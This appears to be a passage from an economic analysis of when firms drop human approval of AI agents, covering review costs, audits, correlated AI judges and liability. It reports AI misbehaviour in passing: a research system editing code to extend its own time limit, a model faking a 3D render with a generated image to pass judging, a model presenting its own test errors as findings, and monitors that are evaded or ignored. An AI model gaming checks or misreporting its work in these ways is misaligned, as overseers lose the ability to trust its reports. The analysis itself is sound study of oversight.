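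If waiting takes up 80% of all session time, removing it would make sessions five times as fast. But if waiting accounts for 80% of the delays, and delays take up half of a session, removing it would make sessions only 1.7 times as fast. An idle session also does little to slow the research if the employee is busy with another one. So neither figure is enough to work out how much faster the research itself would go without people.

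People have also tended to keep the decisions where a delay matters little. If a training run takes 60 days, a two-day meeting about whether to start it adds about 3% to the total time, and a mistake could be extremely damaging. Companies that weigh the delay against the risk would hand these decisions over last. Dropping the meeting becomes more tempting if training runs get much shorter, or if a company believes that a small lead will let it pull permanently ahead of its rivals.

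Stopping an agent is more urgent than starting a project. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. As at Knight Capital, an automatic stop would have acted much sooner, and people could then have decided whether to resume. But automatic stops would interrupt work whenever the monitor was wrong, and perhaps a lot of work, given how many transcripts the monitors flag.

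Pistillo and colleagues also warn that many flags could arrive at once. A company that reviews 50 flags a week would need almost two years to clear 5,000, though it could presumably assign more people in an emergency. Their figures come from voluntary company reports that use different measures, so they are more reliable for judging the direction of change than for comparing companies.

### Testing whether a market is latency-sensitive

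A market is latency-sensitive for a firm if waiting for approval costs it more than the approval is worth. To estimate the cost of waiting, let *V* be the value of an opportunity to the firm, *A* the time approval takes and *T* the average time before the opportunity disappears. If it is equally likely to disappear at any moment, then

*d* = *V*(1 − e^(−*A*/*T*))

Suppose *V* is $100 and approval takes ten minutes.

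| Average life of the opportunity | Chance of losing it | Cost of waiting, *d* |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.7% | $0.69 |
| One hour | 15% | $15 |
| Ten minutes | 63% | $63 |
| One minute | Over 99.9% | $100 |

In the earlier worked example, review cost $20 and prevented $100 of expected loss. A firm that bears half of that loss saves $50 by spending $20 on review, so it can afford to lose up to $30 by waiting. It breaks even when opportunities last 28 minutes on average, or just under three minutes if it approves in one minute instead of ten. The time *A* has to include the wait before anyone looks at the request, which may be much longer than the review itself.

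A firm can check the estimate by delaying a random tenth of its AI's offers by ten minutes, without reviewing them, and comparing their average profit with that of the rest. If the averages are about the same, the only expense of a ten-minute approval is the reviewer's pay. When each step of a project depends on the one before, the delays add up, and ten minutes at each of 200 steps comes to more than 33 hours. The firm would then have to delay every step of some projects and compare them with the others once all are finished.

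## The cost of checking what an autonomous system did

In the worked example, a human review costs $20, but real verification costs range from a fraction of a cent to more than the task is worth. Checking is cheapest when a computer can do it. If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, usually in far less time than it took to find the proof. A programmer can likewise run automated tests on new code in minutes. Neither check requires anyone to know how the AI found the answer.

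Checking is hardest when the outcome takes years to appear. A company may wait five years to learn whether an AI's expansion plan worked, and even then the result may owe more to a recession than to the plan. Catalini and colleagues give the example of thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could establish its long-term effects. They suggest that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because users can judge the output in seconds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software accounted for nearly half of the actions AI agents took through the company's programming interface. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test, and that checking may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance.

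A quick check can miss problems it doesn't test for. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the right one. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how Sakana AI set a time limit on experiments run by its automated research system. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A test of whether each experiment finished within its limit would have missed this.

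Human approval is probably most secure when a person can check the work quickly but no program can check it reliably, as with a contract that takes a lawyer an hour to check. If a program can check the work, a firm doesn't need a person to approve it, so cheap checking doesn't necessarily keep people in charge. If checking takes an expert several months, few firms will pay for it.

### Two costs and four zones

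Catalini and colleagues rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. The cost to automate task *i* is

*c*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) = *i*/*K*<sub>C</sub>

where *K*<sub>C</sub> combines computing power with reusable knowledge. The cost to verify it is

*c*<sub>H</sub>(*i*) = *w* × *t*<sub>fb</sub>(*i*)/*S*<sub>nm</sub>

where *w* is the wage, *t*<sub>fb</sub> is the time before the true outcome appears, and *S*<sub>nm</sub> is the experience of the people checking. A firm automates a task if *c*<sub>A</sub> is below *w*, and can afford to check it if *c*<sub>H</sub> is below *B*, the most it will pay for a check. This gives four zones.

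| | Checking costs less than *B* | Checking costs more than *B* |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone, e.g. code with thorough tests | Runaway risk zone, e.g. a long-term investment strategy |
| A person is cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone, e.g. mending a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone, e.g. rebuilding trust after a merger |

As *K*<sub>C</sub> grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. The share of tasks that AI does more cheaply is *wK*<sub>C</sub>, so doubling *K*<sub>C</sub> doubles the share until it reaches 1. If checking gets cheaper more slowly than *K*<sub>C</sub> grows, more work falls into the runaway risk zone. There, a human-directed firm must either turn the work down or pay more for checks than the checks save it, while an autonomous rival does the work unchecked.

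Catalini and colleagues prove that the automated share of work approaches 1 as *K*<sub>C</sub> grows, and that the share both automated and checked can't exceed the share people can afford to check. They assume that human time and experience keep checking expensive. They don't estimate either cost from data, and they allow that better monitoring tools could shorten *t*<sub>fb</sub>.

The formula for the cost of checking is the least convincing part, because it multiplies the checker's wage by the entire wait for the outcome. At $100 an hour, an outcome that takes three years (about 6,000 working hours) to appear costs $600,000 to verify, before the adjustment for experience. Catalini and colleagues defend this because the checker is answerable for the result throughout. But a bank doesn't pay a loan officer to watch each loan full time until it is repaid. Most of the cost of a long wait is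 the risk of a loss, and a firm with plenty of capital can carry that risk without taking up an expert's time.

### How much a firm will spend on checking

In the second part of the model, the firm chooses *B* to minimise

C(*B*) + *ℓ*(1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*<sub>v</sub>(*B*))*L*<sub>a</sub>

- C(*B*) is the firm's total spending on checks.
- *L*<sub>a</sub> is the amount of work its AI agents do, counted here in tasks.
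- *s*<sub>v</sub>(*B*) is the share of that work the firm can afford to check.
- *τ* is alignment, from 0 to 1, so 1 − *τ* is roughly the share of unchecked tasks that go wrong.
- *ℓ* is what the firm pays for each of those failures, through lawsuits, fines, insurance or lost reputation.

Raising *B* slightly adds C′(*B*) to spending and takes *ℓ*(1 − *τ*)*L*<sub>a</sub>*s*<sub>v</sub>′(*B*) off the cost of failures. The firm stops where the two are equal:

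C′(*B*) = *ℓ*(1 − *τ*)*L*<sub>a</sub>*s*<sub>v</sub>′(*B*)

The right-hand side approaches zero as *ℓ* does. The firm is then minimising C(*B*) alone, so it sets *B* as low as it can. It may know that its agents do harm, but checking them would only add to its costs.

For example, suppose that 2% of tasks go wrong, each failure does $10,000 of harm, and a check always catches the fault. Suppose also that the cost of a check is spread evenly across tasks, from nothing to $400. The condition then reduces to *B* = *ℓ*(1 − *τ*), so the firm checks a task only if the check costs less than the loss it expects to pay for.

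| Share of loss borne, λ | *ℓ* | *B* | Tasks checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $200 | 50% |
| 0.5 | $5,000 | $100 | 25% |
| 0.1 | $1,000 | $20 | 5% |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | None |

This applies the earlier cost comparison, without delay or customer preferences, to tasks that differ in how much they cost to check. The firm that bears a tenth of the loss checks only the 5% of its work that is cheapest to check. It learns little from those checks about the rest, which may fail more often.

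Each task needs its own check, so the number of tasks cancels out here. Catalini and colleagues instead find that a firm with more agents sets a higher *B*. Their result depends on leaving *L*<sub>a</sub> out of C(*B*), which assumes that the same spending can cover any amount of work. That may be nearly true of monitoring software, but it isn't true of human reviewers, whose limited time is the paper's main theme.

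As in the earlier comparison, better AI makes checks less worthwhile, and a firm that checks less has less evidence that its AI is better. Catalini and colleagues, like Pinter, expect firms to spend too little on checking because other firms share the benefits, such as better tools and knowledge of common faults.

### How people use their power to approve

The model assumes that a check works if the firm pays for it. The best evidence on whether human approvals work comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before running a command.

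In Anthropic's autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. On the programming interface, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic used Claude to classify these actions and found that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

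Users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This could mean that nearly all the requests are safe, so Anthropic tested 1,053 paid professionals by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, an AI system that sorts commands into safe and risky, blocked 89% of the same commands.

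The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. Having a person review every command in addition to the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the testers and the classifier seem to have overlooked some of the same dangers.

Anthropic sells this product, so it has an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial setting, and a developer might be more careful with an employer's database. Even so, the drop over a session is hard to dismiss, and it fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that people investigate less when proposals are usually good.

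In August 2026, Anthropic replaced manual approval with the classifier as the default for new sessions on several plans. A supplier decision like this can remove approvals at many firms at once.

People review plans quite differently than commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Some rejections will reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake in the plan, but users are clearly reading the plans. A human-directed firm may therefore get more from approving one plan than from approving 100 commands, and at a lower cost.

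### Whether long use makes reviewers worse

Besides getting tired during a session, people may lose the skills they need for checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, although the operator still has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Operators also lose track of what is happening, because watching a process takes less thought than running it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed the tests.

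Catalini and colleagues model a related problem, in which firms automate the routine work that trains future experts. Experience settles at (*T*<sub>m</sub> + *T*<sub>sim</sub>)/*d*, where *T*<sub>m</sub> is the share of time people spend on routine work, *T*<sub>sim</sub> the share they spend practising in simulations, and *d* the rate at which skills fade. If routine work falls from 60% of people's time to 20% and nobody practises in simulations, experience falls by two-thirds. Checking then costs three times as much, but only if wages stay the same. They also consider the case in which experts' pay rises faster than their experience, where their formula implies that losing experience makes checking cheaper.

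The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence on AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues' article is a position paper that relies partly on evidence from older kinds of automation and on developers' own reports. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, which suggests fatigue or habit rather than lost skill. Experienced users interrupt more often, which is, if anything, evidence against the argument. A study that followed the same reviewers for several years and regularly tested them with planted faults would provide stronger evidence.

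Firms can protect these skills by rotating reviewers, training them and having them do some of the work themselves. This adds to the cost of review. An autonomous firm avoids the expense, but may have nobody able to take over when its AI fails.

### Where checking goes when approvals stop

When people stop approving each step an agent takes, they can still oversee its work before, during and after the task. Suppose a company lets an agent book staff travel. Before the agent starts, the company sets which accounts it may use and how much it may spend. While the agent works, software logs its actions and blocks any booking above the limit. Afterwards, an auditor compares the tickets with the requests and tries to correct mistakes.

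A manager setting the system's scope can't foresee every situation. A log is useful during the work only if somebody reads it or software acts on it, and an audit may come too late to recover the money spent on a non-refundable ticket.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents and found that developers describe their logs much more often than their ways of stopping or reversing an action.

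| Feature | Documents that clearly describe it |
|---|---|
| Logs or monitoring | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to reverse or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for affected people to challenge the action | 1 |

One person did most of the classification, and the systems may have controls their developers didn't describe. The pattern still matters to a firm choosing an agent, because a detailed log helps the firm explain a loss but doesn't prevent it.

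The remaining approvals are best placed just before actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person would approve eight actions in every 1,000 instead of all of them. If each approval took the same time, the firm's review costs would fall by more than 99%. The firm could still be human-directed, since its people would approve many of the consequential actions. Some reversible actions also do serious harm before anyone reverses them, so the firm would need approvals for those too.

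### What a 5% audit can find

Many firms will check a random sample of their AI's work. Suppose a firm completes 10,000 tasks a month and one in 1,000 has a fault, or about ten a month. The firm checks 500 tasks, or 5%, and its auditors recognise every fault they see.

The chance that a month's sample contains no fault is 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 61%, so in most months the audit finds nothing wrong. The firm needs about six months to be 95% sure of finding at least one fault. In a year, it would check 6,000 tasks and find about six faults, and miss about 114 others in the tasks it didn't check. Six faults in 6,000 tasks would also leave the true rate uncertain, between about one in 2,700 and one in 460.

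At $20 a check, the audit costs $10,000 a month. If each fault costs $10,000 and the auditors prevent that loss whenever they find a fault, the audit saves an average of $5,000 a month, half of what it costs. Checking every task would produce a larger net loss, because it would cost $200,000 a month to prevent $100,000 of losses.

The audit becomes worthwhile if the faults share a cause. An agent that misreads one supplier's invoices will do so every time, so finding one error lets the firm fix the cause and save up to $100,000 a month. The audit takes two months on average to find the first error, by which time about 20 have occurred. Sampling therefore works well against repeated, moderate losses but offers little protection against a rare mistake that could ruin the firm.

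Firms can find more faults by checking the tasks that look most suspicious. If monitoring software picks out 500 tasks that contain half of the month's ten faults, auditors who check those tasks will find five, compared with an average of 0.5 in 500 tasks chosen at random. They should still check some tasks at random, because otherwise they will never learn what the software misses.

### AI reviewers and shared errors

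The main counterargument is that AI can check AI. An automated review may cost cents, while a human review costs $20. Software also doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. However, the classifier missed 12% of the synthetic examples Apollo Research used to attack it, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic improved it.

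Catalini and colleagues model the risk of shared blind spots as a "correlation penalty". When AI replaces human checkers, this penalty multiplies the rate at which agents drift from people's intentions. They assume the penalty is much greater than 1 but don't measure it.

Other researchers have measured how often AI reviewers make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted answers. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much independent evidence as

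*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

If two judges are each wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both are wrong with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 8%, both are wrong 0.64% of the time if their errors are independent, but 4.8% of the time if the correlation is 0.56. At that correlation, the second judge catches about 40% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 92% if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the trusted answers, which would make both judges look wrong when they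 were right.

Using a different company's model to check the work helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But on one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, the leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. Combining leading models with weaker ones gave more independent evidence but not always more accurate decisions. A different kind of AI judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models tended to be wrong in the same places as language models.

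Adding a second model as a reviewer can still be worth the small cost. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had apparently written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from its being a different model. The study is small, and Song had to exclude some records of doubtful origin.

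These measurements confirm that AI reviewers share errors, but they don't show that firms would do better with human reviewers. In Anthropic's test, the people approving commands did far worse than the classifier. People may do better on work that needs knowledge of a customer or a local market, though none of these studies tested that.

Once AI review is cheap, the value of a human reviewer depends on how many of the AI reviewer's misses the person catches. In the earlier example, AI review left errors in 1% of tasks, and a person who caught half of them saved $50 a task. If people catch only 5% of them, as Anthropic's testers did with the commands the classifier missed, human review saves $5 a task and isn't worth the $20 it costs. A firm can estimate how many its own reviewers catch by collecting errors that its AI reviewer has missed and planting them in the work its human reviewers check.

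## What human direction adds, and whether customers pay for it

Besides catching errors, a person in charge may know something the AI doesn't or choose a better goal for it. Either contribution raises *e* in the cost comparison, because the work gets worse without her. Customers may also pay extra to have a person in charge even if the work is no better, which raises *m*.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

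*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The table gives the gap as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

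| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended work | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

One set of experiments shows how the last two rows can arise. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. A firm that kept these people in charge would have made 40 more mistakes per 1,000 reviews than one that left the decision to the AI. With bird photographs, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. Leaving the decision to the AI would therefore have added 170 mistakes per 1,000 photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest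 that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

These experiments used AI systems from before mid-2023, so the overall average is a poor guide to current models. The effect of relative skill is more likely to hold for newer models, and it implies that once AI outperforms people at a task, putting a person in charge tends to make the result worse. But in over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to show a benefit.

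Newer studies of language models fit this pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues gave doctors an AI designed for joint diagnosis. The doctors scored 82 to 85% with it and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than the doctors who used it. Anthropic's test of approvals also fits the pattern, since people added almost nothing to the classifier.

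Bean and colleagues found a much larger gap in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), which tested 1,298 members of the public on medical scenarios. Language models given the full scenario identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, partly because they left out important details. Real patients would also leave out details when talking to an autonomous AI doctor, so making the AI autonomous would not raise accuracy to 95%.

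Most of these studies also gave the AI all the information it needed. In practice, a manager may have learned something over lunch that isn't in any file, such as that a customer is about to cancel.

### Chess and forecasting

In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. They beat teams that included grandmasters, largely because they were good at deciding which positions each program should analyse. Better programs soon made that skill nearly worthless, as Gwern describes. But a computer had already beaten the world champion in a match in 1997, so human direction remained useful for about a decade after that.

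AI has gained on humans much faster in forecasting contests. In 2025, Metaculus, which runs such contests, reported first that professional forecasters "crush" bots and later that they maintain a "clear lead". By July 2026, AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

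Some of ForecastBench's questions come with a market price, which weakens the newer result. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than the price they saw, so a system could rank highly by copying that price.

A person who is only as accurate as the AI can still improve a forecast, because a firm can average the two. If their errors are the same size and have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the mean squared error by 10%. Even after the AI becomes more accurate, giving the person's forecast some weight reduces the error until her typical error reaches 1/0.8, or 1.25, times the AI's. A central bank might well pay for that improvement in an inflation forecast, but a shop that forecasts sales of 5,000 products every night would not.

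### An AI shopkeeper

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a tiny shop in the company's San Francisco office. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. In June 2025, Anthropic said it would not hire the system to run an office vending business. By December, newer models and tools had made the shop profitable, but The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate the AI and that it made legal errors. For example, it was willing to fix a price for onions to be delivered later, although a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

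The shop's profit shows that an AI can run a simple business, but not whether a human manager would have earned more, because Anthropic had no comparable shop run by a person. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) made that comparison in a simulation where each player started with $500 and ran a vending machine. The best AI finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person tested, but its worst run ended with $476. The AI was therefore already better on average in early 2025, and a human manager would have been most useful for stopping the bad runs.

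AI models still make many mistakes in office processes. On a business automation test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 51.4% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

In a separate experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents trade goods on behalf of its employees, who could not approve or refuse the deals. It ran the market four times, changing the models in some runs, and the employees exchanged the goods traded in one of the runs. A fifth run in which employees could approve or refuse each deal would have measured what approval adds.

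### Whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's work. The best score rose from 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025 to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, about twice as much as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

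This rise matters commercially. Suppose, for example, that a professional charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $100, and checking the result takes $50 worth of a person's time. If the attempt fails, the professional does the whole project.

| Share of AI attempts that succeed | Average cost per project |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $735 |
| 15.8% | $655 |
| 25% | $600 |
| 41.3% | $502 |

Trying the AI first therefore started to save money only in the second half of 2026. The human-directed firm now makes its product for less than a firm that uses no AI. An autonomous firm that sent out every result unchecked would disappoint most of its customers. In practice, a professional can often repair a failed attempt for less than $600, which makes combining people and AI cheaper still.

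AI was not ready to do the checking when the Center for AI Safety tested it on these projects. The center's automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D model to notice. Firms also can't check only the long projects, because the AI models' success rate was no lower on projects that had taken professionals longer.

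The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. All of these tasks still counted as failures, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

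*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports Epoch's November tests of six models, two of them newly released. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble identifying the important results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system that is supposed to review itself.

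A person can become unnecessary more suddenly than these scores suggest. Someone still has to read the whole piece of work to find what is wrong with it when the score is 82%, but not when it is 100%. Epoch dropped basic charts from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

However, nearly all these tests start after a person has chosen the project and written the brief. In early 2026, Epoch AI noted that models had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. One possible reason is that choosing and describing the task is a large part of many jobs. No test described here compares the goals an AI would set for a company with those its managers would.

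### What customers pay for a person

The clearest evidence that people prefer human decisions comes from medicine. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people would pay less for care from a computer than for equally accurate care from a person, partly because they expected a computer to overlook what was unusual about them. The resistance disappeared when a doctor made the decision with the AI's support, which is what a human-directed clinic would offer.

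Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021), in *Preference for Human (vs. Robotic) Labor is Stronger in Symbolic Consumption Contexts*, found that customers favoured human work more strongly for goods that express something about the buyer than for practical goods. For example, a buyer might pay extra for a hand-sewn wedding dress but not for hand-sewn dishcloths.

Customers who prefer a human service can come to prefer an AI one as they get used to it. In spring 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco charged an average of $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Riders paid about $5 to $6 more to travel without a driver, partly because of the novelty. The preference for a human doctor may last longer, because patients can't judge a cancer diagnosis within minutes, as they can a taxi ride.

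Evidence from freelance work is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than for similar projects, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Freelancers on hourly contracts also worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Clients apparently bought more human time without paying much more per hour. AI-related projects may just be larger, so these figures don't measure what clients would pay to have a person direct an AI.

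### Human contact without human control

Customers who prefer people will keep human-directed firms in business only if they want people to control the decisions. If they only want human contact, an autonomous firm can hire people to provide it. Betterment, an American investment service, charged 0.25% of a customer's savings a year in 2025 for automated management and 0.65% for a plan that included access to human advisers. Software managed the portfolio under both plans, so a customer with $200,000 paid an extra $800 a year for access to the advisers.

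Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that about 80% of job tasks, by working time, are exposed to language models or robots. The remaining tasks are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack. Nurses therefore have some protection from automation, but their managers may not. An AI could decide how many nurses each ward gets and which patients go home, and patients would still see a nurse every few hours.

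Customers can value human work without valuing human direction of AI. Millions of people still watch human chess players who would lose to a program on a phone. These viewers want to see humans play, and would object if the players consulted the program. Their demand supports tournaments, but it doesn't help a firm whose staff direct AI.

Business customers ask for control more explicitly. Investors in private equity funds often insist on a "key person" clause, which suspends new investments if named managers leave. Consulting contracts may name staff whom the supplier can't replace without the client's consent. These customers pay for particular people's judgment and for someone to answer for the result.

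A firm can make a named person responsible for AI work without having that person review much of it. If a manager who costs $200,000 a year takes responsibility for 100,000 AI tasks a year, that adds $2 to the cost of each task. If reviewing a task costs $20, an autonomous firm could put the manager's name on the contract instead and save $18 a task. Customers who want real control therefore need to specify which actions require approval and ask to see how often the approver refuses. Some customers may settle for very little control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

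### How fast the human contribution is shrinking

At the end of 2026, human direction probably still improves open-ended research, design work and most complete freelance projects, as well as decisions that depend on information the AI doesn't have. It adds little to forecasts and almost nothing to chess moves. In medicine, it brings little or no measured gain in accuracy, so human-directed firms there depend more on patients' preferences and on laws that require a human decision.

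The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of the pace. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the odds that the best AI would complete a project rose 27-fold, from about 0.026 to 0.70. If they kept rising at that rate, the share of projects it completes would pass 90% in the second half of 2027. In the freelance example, suppose delivering bad work costs the firm $500 in refunds and lost business. The $50 check then pays for itself as long as more than one project in ten would fail without it. On this projection, firms would have reason to drop the check within a year.

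The projection rests on very few scores, and the testers also gave newer models better tools and larger budgets. Progress will differ between kinds of work. In the Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 results, models finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes but could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. A design studio could therefore stop checking its AI's illustrations long before it trusted the AI to test a game.

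## Liability and fiduciary duties as a price on autonomous operation

Whether a firm can afford to stop checking its AI's work depends partly on what it pays when the AI makes a mistake. A dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere, but an injured pedestrian or a rejected job applicant never chose the firm and can usually seek redress only through the courts. Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, therefore strongly affects λ, the share of the loss that the firm bears.

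The λ that comes from liability is roughly the product of three fractions: the share of victims who win a claim, the share of their loss that damages cover, and the share of those damages the firm can pay. In the worked example, human review costs $25 and prevents $100 of loss, so it pays for itself once λ reaches 0.25. If 30% of victims win and damages cover 80% of their loss, λ is 0.24 for a firm that can pay in full, and dropping the review is slightly cheaper. A law that increased victims' success rate to 40% by giving them better access to evidence would raise λ to 0.32, and the firm would keep the review.

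### Care and the amount of activity

Liability can change both how carefully a firm works and how much work it takes on. Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that liability rules differ in how they affect these two choices.

- Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less than reasonable care. American courts often use Judge Learned Hand's test, under which a firm should take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. A $25 review that prevents $100 of harm passes easily.
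- Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The owner of a tiger is in this position in many places.
- Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product. The victim usually has to show a defect but, under the strict form of the rule, not carelessness.

In the worked example, the AI's errors cause $200 of expected harm per task without review and $100 with it. The figures in the table apply if courts make no mistakes, every victim sues and firms can pay. The last column gives the minimum a firm must earn from a task, before subtracting review costs and damages, for it to take the task on.

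| Rule | Cost per task with review | Cost per task without review | Firm takes tasks that earn more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25 | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence | $25 | $200 | $25 |
| Strict liability | $125 | $200 | $125 |
| Product liability, with the AI's supplier adding $200 to every customer's price | $225 | $200 | $200 |

If a task earns $60, a firm under a negligence rule reviews it and keeps $35, while the errors the reviewer misses cost other people $100. Under strict liability, the firm turns the task down, which is better for society. Shavell concluded that both rules lead firms to take proper care, but only strict liability also leads them to do the right amount of a risky activity, at least where victims can do little to protect themselves. This difference matters more for software than for most businesses because a firm can multiply the number of tasks its AI performs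 without hiring anyone.

The last row assumes that every error counts as a defect and that the supplier can't tell which customers review the AI's work. All customers then pay the same surcharge, so each saves $25 by dropping its reviewer. The rule limits use of the AI but doesn't reward customers for checking its work. A supplier could reward checking by charging careful customers $100 less. The supplier can see whether a customer has switched approvals on, but not whether anybody reads the requests.

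A negligence rule gives human-directed firms the largest advantage, up to $175 a task, but only if courts regard human review as part of reasonable care. If a court accepts an automated check instead, the autonomous firm owes nothing for the errors that remain and saves the reviewer's wages. In Anthropic's test of command approvals, the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did, so a court could sensibly prefer the classifier. Strict liability avoids the question because the firm pays for the harm it does, whatever precautions it took.

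### Firms that cannot pay

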